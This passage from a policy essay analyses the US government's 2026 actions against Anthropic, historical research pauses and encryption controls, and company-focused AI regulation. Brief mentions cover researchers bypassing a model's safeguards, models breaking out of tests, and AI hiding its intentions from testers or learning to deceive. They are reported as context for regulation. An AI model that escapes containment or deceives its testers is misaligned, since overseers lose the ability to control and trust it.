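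Much of the difference comes from how far judges defer to officials. The government had argued that judges should defer most when officials predict threats to national security, according to Law & Crime. The same three judges had already refused in April to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Deference makes some sense here, because judges know little about military operations and people could die while officials wait for proof of sabotage.

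The wording of the 2018 law probably mattered too. If "any person" can pose a supply-chain risk, the government may not need to show that a supplier is hostile. But every AI company can influence its next model, so this reading could cover any developer in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law requires.

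The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, despite Lin's ruling against the other designation.

### The June export controls

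On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

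Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had often sent private letters of this kind to companies exporting chips to China. But the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless judged the legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear.

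| | Supply-chain designation | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Anthropic might interfere with military systems | Foreign users might obtain dangerous hacking abilities |
| Legal basis | Two laws on risky government suppliers | Export law |
| Who lost access | Federal agencies and defence contractors | All users of both models |
| Chance to respond first | An ultimatum, but no chance to answer the evidence | None |
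| Outcome | One designation remains in force | The Commerce Department withdrew the controls after 18 days |

The June order had a much clearer safety purpose. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* points out that if a public model might help foreign spies attack computer networks, the cautious choice is to stop access first and examine the details later. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. If so, switching off Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have used those models instead.

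Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its promises. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter interrupts harmless coding work more often.

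### Safety benefit and social cost

The designation probably had no safety benefit. The Pentagon could have removed any risk to its own systems by ending its purchases and telling contractors not to use Claude in those systems. The designation may even have made AI less safe, if it discouraged other developers from restricting dangerous military uses.

The export controls probably brought a small benefit through the new filter and closer government testing. Officials might have got both without shutting down the models, since Anthropic was already working with government testers before the launch.

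The social cost was moderate. Agencies and contractors had to replace a tool they had already approved, and in June users around the world lost access to two models for nearly three weeks. Most could switch to another model, which limited the harm. But some European politicians described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

### Why singling out one firm sets a dangerous precedent

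If a general rule costs each of 20 developers $100 million, the total is $2 billion and all 20 have a reason to object. If an order instead costs one developer $2 billion, fewer businesses complain, and that developer's rivals may gain the customers it loses. Society then loses much less than the company does, because most of the money goes to a competitor.

The other 19 developers have still learned what can happen to a company that refuses an official. A developer might now accept a contract clause that its engineers consider dangerous, or stop criticising the government in public. No budget records these decisions as a cost. In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. The appeals court's phrase about harm to "a single private company" leaves out this effect.

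Rules that apply to everyone give some protection against abuse, because an official who uses one to hurt a critic must also burden his friends. The US Constitution reflects this concern by forbidding Congress to pass laws that punish a named person without trial. But that ban is aimed at legislators, so a company that the executive branch singles out must rely mainly on other protections, such as free speech and due process.

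Acting against one firm can be justified, as it was when regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. A useful test is whether officials would have treated a rival the same way on the same evidence. The designation does badly on this test. Governments normally reserve the label for companies from hostile countries, as one of Anthropic's lawyers argued in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Hegseth chose the outcome before anyone had assessed the risk.

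The export controls do better. Officials had a report of a specific weakness, and they withdrew the order after Anthropic fixed it. They also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But officials published no standard for when a weakness justifies a shutdown, and left other models with the same ability online.

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) noted "bad blood" between the people involved in both disputes. There is no good evidence that Lutnick acted out of spite, but the events of March gave outsiders more reason to suspect it. When a government uses security powers against a critic, its later warnings are harder to believe, even when they are sincere.

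### Should officials get new powers over AI?

Opponents of new powers can argue that if officials stretched a law about sabotage to punish a critic, they would find a law about dangerous AI even easier to misuse. Courts may also act too late. Lin took 17 days to suspend the March measures, which was fast for a court, but customers had already begun looking for alternatives.

Supporters can reply that the lack of an AI law did not protect Anthropic. Officials used older laws, and the June order gave the company no hearing and the public no explanation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

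The episode strengthens the case for giving officials narrow powers, with a clear standard of evidence and early review by a judge, rather than broad discretion. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have some safeguards of this kind, including written reasons, time limits and the clause meant to stop officials from using other laws instead.

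## Earlier restrictions: gene research pauses and encryption controls

The government's actions against Anthropic are too recent for anyone to know what later officials will use them to justify, but enough time has passed to see the effects of older restrictions. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, the US government stopped funding others in 2014, and in the 1990s it tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad.

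### The 1974 pause on gene splicing

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA, and usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A worried microbiologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg asked other scientists for their views and postponed the experiment.

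Three years later Berg and ten colleagues went further. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called on scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

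They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also set out how the pause should end. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, would study the hazards and write guidelines, and scientists from around the world would meet early the next year.

The pause had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California, with 16 journalists watching, and agreed on 27 February 1975 to end the seven-month pause and resume work under strict rules.

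In June 1976 NIH issued its guidelines, which matched the precautions to the risk, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withhold grants from scientists who ignored the rules, and other agencies made the few private laboratories comply. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In 1979 NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli* because no experiment had done any harm.

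The delay to research was short, but Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, spent a third to a half of his working hours on the dispute for two years, while opponents went to court and city councils held angry hearings.

The pause probably prevented little direct harm. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were right. Nobody could have known this in 1974, so the pause may still have been a sensible precaution. Berg thought the main benefit was public trust, which scientists gained because those raising the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments. This trust helped them avoid restrictive laws. He doubted that the approach would work for newer disputes in which people had money at stake or had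 already taken sides, and both are true of AI.

The guidelines lasted far longer than the pause. In August 2026, after almost 50 years, NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards but cut paperwork for low-risk research (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The temporary pause did lead to permanent regulation, but the rules loosened with experience and an industry grew up under them.

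### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn what might evolve in nature. On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014).

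The pause applied only to researchers seeking new federal funding. Officials encouraged those with existing grants or private funding to stop too, but could not punish them for carrying on. The head of a funding agency could exempt urgent work. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials expected to take less than a year.

In December 2017, after 38 months, NIH lifted its pause on funding gain-of-function research and replaced it with a system in which the health department reviewed risky proposals one by one (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)). The pause had stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who wanted the pause to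 cover privately funded work too, said such experiments had done "almost nothing" to prepare the world for a pandemic. NIH director Francis Collins considered them important for developing countermeasures.

The fact that nobody can show the pause prevented an outbreak is only weak evidence that it was useless. Suppose each of the 11 projects that never got an exemption had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic. Over three years, the pause would have removed a risk of about 3%. That could easily justify delaying 11 projects, even though there would have been about a 97% chance of no epidemic without the pause.

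The restriction later returned in a harsher form. Universities had prepared for a stricter review policy due to start on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to replace that policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until they had done so (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). The replacement took more than 14 months.

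The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for this research outright. The ban covers work on any biological agent, not just three kinds of virus, if it could have serious consequences for society and might produce one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Privately funded research remains legal, but officials are considering how to restrict it too.

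Forty projects were suspended in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In July, NIH kept the suspended projects on hold until it had written detailed rules and a new review board existed (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

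This is the best evidence in either biological case for a harmful precedent effect. Officials reused the 2014 method of withholding grants, but applied it to far more research and turned a pause into a ban. However, the COVID-19 pandemic came in between, and many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The government might well have acted after that even without the 2014 pause.

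### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to export them. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

From 1992 officials quickly approved exports of mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser in about eight days, using spare time on roughly 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every possible 128-bit key, the length used in Netscape's American version, was infeasible.

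The rules were hard to enforce against individuals. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible illegal export, a crime that carried up to ten years in prison. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The government did not stop people from exporting books, so anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

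The government also tried to shape encryption inside the United States. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into two halves and stored at two agencies.
2. During a call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified it and contained the key for that call in scrambled form.
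3. Police with legal authority to tap the call could obtain both halves, combine them and listen in.

Companies did not have to use the chip, but the administration hoped that government purchases would make it a standard. Few customers wanted a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the identifying data and keep the strong encryption without giving the police access. The chip was defunct by 1996.

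Some officials then wanted to go further, and in 1997 the House Intelligence Committee backed a bill that would have banned the sale of new encryption products in the United States unless police could read the encrypted data. The bill never became law. American software companies were losing foreign customers to rivals that faced no such export restrictions, and banks and online shops needed strong encryption to protect payments. In January 2000 the government gave in and relaxed most of its export controls. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified officials. Some controls remain, including on exports to embargoed countries.

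The controls presumably helped American spies read some foreign messages for longer, but the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't estimate the benefit. The harm to security continued after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

### What the Bernstein case settled

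Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, so the First Amendment can protect it. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and offered no proper review by a court.

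The ruling carries less legal weight than its reputation suggests. The same court withdrew it that September to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules first and the rehearing never took place. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still binds federal courts in four states. Neither court ruled out all restrictions on code. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because of what the program did.

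For AI, the cases most strongly protect research papers and human-readable source code, including much of the research that the draft compute treaty would restrict.

Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read them as an explanation. The judges in *Bernstein* left open whether their reasoning covered object code, the machine-readable form of software, and weights are more like object code than source code. A developer could reply that researchers study published weights to learn how models work. Courts might accept this and still allow restrictions on weights that could help someone build a weapon.

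The cases have little to do with limits on training a model or building a data centre, since those limits regulate what a company does with its machines. But the procedural part of *Bernstein* matters for the FRONTIER Act, because if courts treated model weights as speech, the bill's 45-day gap in judicial review would be its easiest part to challenge in court.

### Could an AI pause become indefinite?

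Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a temporary halt to AI might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that governments would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote the draft treaty.)

He described three ways this could happen. Governments might ban the technology, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary pause. Germany suspended its older nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to close all its reactors permanently. Or governments might keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He compared this to American nuclear power, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

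He gave two reasons why an AI pause in particular would tend to continue. If developers had to prove that a new system was safe, they might fail for decades, because a dangerous AI could hide its intentions from testers. The compute overhang would grow in the meantime, so ending the pause would look more dangerous each year. People who wanted to protect their jobs could also take over a policy that began as a safety measure.

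His main worry was that enforcing a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because more people would be able to break the ban as training got cheaper. Critics replied in the comments that governments would give up the pause rather than build a police state, and that a pause needn't be indefinite to be useful.

The encryption controls support those critics. Once anyone could copy strong encryption, the government had to either police its citizens' software or give up the controls. Some officials wanted to police it, but they lost. However, nobody thought PGP might cause human extinction. A government that believed an AI model might do so would tolerate far more surveillance.

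The biological cases are mixed. In 1974 the scientists could show that their work was safe by doing it under containment, starting with bacteria too weak to survive outside. AI developers would find this harder, for the reason Matthew Barnett gives, and the models that broke out of tests in 2026 make containment look less reliable. Barnett listed the 2014 funding pause among those that governments quickly lifted. This was fair in 2023, except that the pause was not lifted quickly, but the 2026 ban now makes the pause look more like support for his argument.

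### Bans that lasted

Matthew Barnett's examples of lasting bans include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. He describes the 1963 test ban treaty as putting an earlier moratorium into law, but that moratorium had collapsed two years before. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they spread radioactive fallout or were easy to detect. It allowed tests underground, and the superpowers went on testing new bombs for decades. France and China did not sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

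The treaty lasted partly because it required so little of governments. It banned the most harmful way of testing and left them another way to get what they wanted. A similar AI rule might forbid testing a dangerous model on a computer connected to the internet but allow the same test on an isolated one.

Bans on human cloning have burdened society even less. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and dozens of countries have since banned human cloning. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so cloning a child would be extremely dangerous, and people who want children nearly always have better options. In 2002, Australia banned cloning babies and cloning embryos for research, and required an independent review of the law within three years. After the review, parliament allowed research cloning under licence, which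 scientists had a strong reason to want, but kept the ban on cloned babies, which almost everybody supported.

### Why some restrictions ended

| Restriction | Planned end | Who could lift it | Who wanted the activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | After a conference and a safety review | The scientists themselves, then NIH | A fast-growing field of biology | Ended after seven months |
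| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | When a new policy was ready, within a year | Federal officials | A few research groups | Ended after 38 months, returned in 2025 |
| Encryption exports | None | Federal officials | Software companies, banks, internet users | Mostly ended in 2000 |
| German reactors, 2011 | After three months | The government, then parliament | A few power companies | Became permanent |
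| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | None | The treaty's members | A few governments, which could test underground | Still in force |
| Cloning of babies | Usually none | Legislatures | Very few people | Still in force |

An expiry date doesn't seem to determine how long a restriction lasts. The German pause became permanent despite having one, and the encryption controls mostly ended even though they had no expiry date. Since 2015, a clause in Congress's annual spending bills has stopped regulators from considering trials of gene-edited embryos. The clause expires with each bill, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it. An expiry date forces politicians to decide again, but if most of them still support the ban, they extend it.

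How widely a technology is used better explains whether restrictions on it last. Encryption had customers in every industry, and they lobbied against the controls for years. Hardly anybody lobbied for human cloning or for nuclear tests that spread fallout. AI has more than a billion users, which suggests that a ban on using it would collapse quickly. A pause on training larger models is different, because people could keep the models they already had and would not know what they were missing. The main opponents would be a few frontier developers and their investors. They are rich and well connected, but Germany's power companies were too, and they did not prevent the country's nuclear phase-out.

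Who can lift a restriction also matters. Officials or scientists could end the three restrictions at the top of the table without a new law. The lasting bans mostly rest on statutes or a treaty, which are harder to undo. These bans may also have lasted partly because legislatures pass such laws only when people already agree that a ban should last. NIH also had a strong motive to let gene splicing resume, since it funded the research. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this a conflict of interest. A neutral regulator might have taken much longer to let the work resume.

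How well a restriction works seems to depend more on whether it binds institutions or individuals than on how long it lasts. NIH could stop a laboratory by withholding one grant, but the encryption export rules failed to stop a single programmer with a free program. Individuals can also break a ban that remains in force. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

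These patterns are only suggestive. Six cases are far too few to separate one cause from another, and people choose such examples because they are famous or support an argument. Counting forgotten pauses that ended quietly would make indefinite bans look rarer, while counting obscure rules that never ended would make them look more common. The cases don't show whether 10% or 50% is the better estimate for AI.

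These earlier cases are more useful for spotting risky designs. Only a new law could end the data centre moratorium, and that was the most common feature among the bans that lasted. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act expire, which makes an indefinite halt less likely, but the gain-of-function case shows how easily officials can bring back a restriction when they don't need a new law to impose it.

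## What changes when rules target companies instead of individuals

The difference between institutions and individuals matters for AI policies, as it did for the earlier restrictions on gene research and encryption. A frontier developer has offices, investors and customers, so it can't easily hide, but someone running a downloaded model at home may leave no trace.

Most of the AI measures compared so far bind companies or governments. But the party with the legal duty isn't always the one being observed, so the table lists them separately. The counts are rough. For American frontier developers, the table uses the range of five to ten that *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates.

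| Measure | Who has the legal duty | Roughly how many | Whose conduct comes under observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges | Nobody | 16 signatories by 2024, six in 2026 | The signatories, if they cooperate |
| California and New York laws | Frontier developers | Five to ten | Developers |
| EU AI Act, frontier chapter | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | A few dozen at most | Developers |
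| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Companies that make or use AI for hiring, credit and similar decisions | Probably many thousands | Those companies and their staff |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Five to ten | Developers |
| Data centre moratorium | Anyone building or upgrading an AI data centre | Probably hundreds | Builders and operators |
| Compute treaty | Governments, which would then bind chip owners and researchers | Two governments at first, but thousands of owners and researchers | Data centres, chip factories and AI researchers |
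| Designation of Anthropic | Federal agencies and defence contractors | Thousands | Contractors that might use Claude |
| June export controls | Anthropic | One | Every user of two models |
| Encryption export controls | Anyone exporting encryption | Potentially any programmer | Software companies and programmers |
| 2014 virus research pause | Researchers seeking federal money | 21 projects at first | Laboratories |
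| Proposed cloud identity rule | Cloud companies | Unclear, because the definition is so wide | All their customers |

The June export controls imposed a duty only on Anthropic, but they also affected individual users. To obey the order, Anthropic needed to know the nationality of everyone using the two models.

### Why it usually costs less to bind companies

A few companies are easier to supervise than many individuals. An agency with 50 inspectors could send five to each of ten developers, but it couldn't usefully watch a million hobbyists. Curl and Rozenshtein add that companies in a concentrated industry are better able to comply and have reputations to protect, so enforcement affects them more.

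Companies can also often prevent harm more cheaply. Tort law, which decides who pays for accidents, has a principle that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Suppose a flaw in a model lets strangers steal data from any business that uses it. The developer could fix the flaw for $5 million. If 10,000 businesses each had to add a filter for $20,000, they would spend $200 million, and some of the filters would be badly made.

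Sometimes the company running an AI app, or its user, can prevent harm more easily than the developer can. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company running the app could have added a warning, and the user could have checked the answer. For deliberate misuse, they suggest the law might focus on the user. That makes sense for ordinary fraud, which the fraudster can avoid by not committing it. Focusing on the user is less useful for catastrophes, because a lawsuit won't deter somebody planning mass murder, and that person could never pay for the damage.

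Loss of control is the clearest case for rules that bind developers. If a model learns to deceive people, it will probably do so during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users will have little ability to detect this.

Inspecting a company also intrudes less on private life than inspecting individuals. An auditor at a frontier developer reads test results and security logs, while an official enforcing a similar rule against individuals would need to know what people keep on their home computers. Much of this advantage disappears if the auditor can read customers' conversations with a chatbot, so a good law would keep those conversations out of routine audits.

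Finally, fines can replace prison in many cases. Few people could pay a fine that matched the harm from a major cyberattack, so laws aimed at individuals tend to rely on prison. A large company can pay, and a government can refund a mistaken fine but can't give back years spent in prison. Still, no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and a company may treat a small fine as a business expense.

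### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A law that regulates AI companies must define which ones it covers. California's law starts with the model and the compute used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose starting with the company instead, an approach called entity-based regulation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could then cover all the company's risky activities, including its security and its internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power stations face.

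They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to danger. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that improved its answers by spending longer on each question. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it.

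Compute is also getting harder to count. Developers restart failed training runs and use some models to generate training data for others, and future models may keep learning after release. A law has to specify which of these operations count, and a company just above the threshold would have a reason to interpret the law in a way that excludes some of its compute. Legislators could instead regulate models that have dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

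Some dangers don't come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Two models might be dangerous only when combined, for example if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make a pathogen.

The Hugging Face hack, a year after the paper, supports this argument. OpenAI's prototype may have fallen below California's compute threshold, but a rule based on the company's spending could have covered it.

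Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally critical of regulating how people use AI, because such rules bind many more parties. They cite HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans or insurance. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, since an algorithm decides who sees the advert. The bill exempted small businesses, but a mid-sized firm that had never built a model could have faced this paperwork.

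American regulators already supervise many financial companies as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a failure anywhere in a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill normally doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Drug regulators can therefore examine products one by one. A frontier model is more like a bank's product, because the developer keeps updating it and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

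One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious in so small an industry.

The objection that a spending threshold misses efficient developers is harder to answer. A company that spent $300 million could build a dangerous model if it had better methods than its rivals. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by covering any company that meets either a spending test or a compute test. The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of test, but a company must meet all of them to enter the upper tiers, so fewer companies would face the stricter duties.

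### How duties reach users: the cloud identity rule

Companies often comply with a duty by checking, monitoring or refusing their customers. The filter that Anthropic added to get its models back online, for example, interrupts some harmless coding work. A proposed American rule would have explicitly required cloud companies to check their customers.

The proposal began as a response to hackers abroad who rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Biden added duties on AI in 2023. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the combined proposal in January 2024 as BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Cloud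 companies would have had to:

- verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records
- ensure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same
- report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with hacking
- restrict or close accounts if the Commerce Secretary linked a person or country to a pattern of hacking

Suppose a student in Ohio rents one chip for an afternoon. The rule is about foreign customers, but the cloud company can't know she is American until it asks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), providers would have had to track the identities of all their customers and verify the identities of foreign ones. Cloud companies had told BIS that they normally required only an email address and a way to pay.

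The proposal also reached well beyond the companies that rent out AI chips. Slack, Duffy and colleagues compare its checks to those in banking and note that its definition included proxy and domain-name services (*Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the definition lacked a "coherent and rational scope" and that companies couldn't tell what an acceptable identity programme would involve.

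Some people who commented on the plan in 2021 doubted it would work, because skilled hackers can evade identity checks. Others expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of whom are hackers, and half the hackers get through with stolen identities. The company would collect records on a million people to stop 50 hackers. This might still be worthwhile if one of the 50 was about to attack a hospital, but the records would also attract thieves.

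A company could have applied for an exemption by showing that it followed good security practices to deter abuse. This might have replaced identity checks with closer monitoring of what customers did, which isn't obviously better for their privacy.

The department had not adopted the rule two years later. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. A March 2025 copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (KYC means "know your customer") still listed it as a proposal, and Curl and Rozenshtein described the policy as "in flux" a year later.

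In November 2026 the government adopted a different rule on remote computing. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from evading chip export controls by renting the chips in third countries. Data centres will have to find out who owns their large corporate customers, but the rule should have little effect on a student renting one chip.

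### Universities, small firms and open-weight developers

A $1 billion spending threshold would probably exempt every university, but rules on their suppliers would still affect them. For example, if Anthropic had kept Fable running only for Americans in response to the June export controls, a university laboratory would have had to stop its foreign doctoral students from using it. Any rule that makes cloud computing slower or more expensive would also hurt a laboratory with a small grant more than it would hurt Google.

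Small firms depend on suppliers too. A ten-person company developing vaccines would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. But if a developer made its model refuse all detailed questions about viruses, the vaccine company would lose a useful tool. A large drug company might be able to negotiate an exception.

Open-weight developers can't pass their duties on to users this way, because they don't control the copies that people download. A duty to monitor users therefore effectively bans them from publishing their weights, whereas developers that keep their weights private can comply at some expense. Such a ban may be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but for most models it would be a considerable loss, partly because open weights let people use AI without a company watching them. Curl and Rozenshtein also question whether it is fair to blame an open developer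 when one of hundreds of applications built on its model fails.

### Companies' rights and market power

American companies have free-speech rights, which helped Anthropic win in California and may also limit what a disclosure law can require. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made lawyers include certain facts in their adverts, but it warned that forcing people to speak can violate the First Amendment as much as silencing them. Curl and Rozenshtein cite xAI's challenge to a California law on disclosing training data. A duty to report how many people an AI system injured would probably survive such a challenge, but a duty to publish an opinion about the chance of catastrophe might be more vulnerable.

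Rules can also protect large companies from competition. If an annual audit costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. A high threshold avoids this by exempting the smaller company, which might help it catch up.

Duties on cloud companies are more likely to entrench the leaders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other developers while also building their own models. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking of customers' work could expose trade secrets. If a rule made these three companies monitor training runs, they might therefore learn what their competitors were doing.

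Having few companies to regulate also creates political risks. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argues that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. Officials can also put informal pressure on a few companies much more easily than on a thousand. In August, ARI (2026) reported that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified.

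### When small models become dangerous

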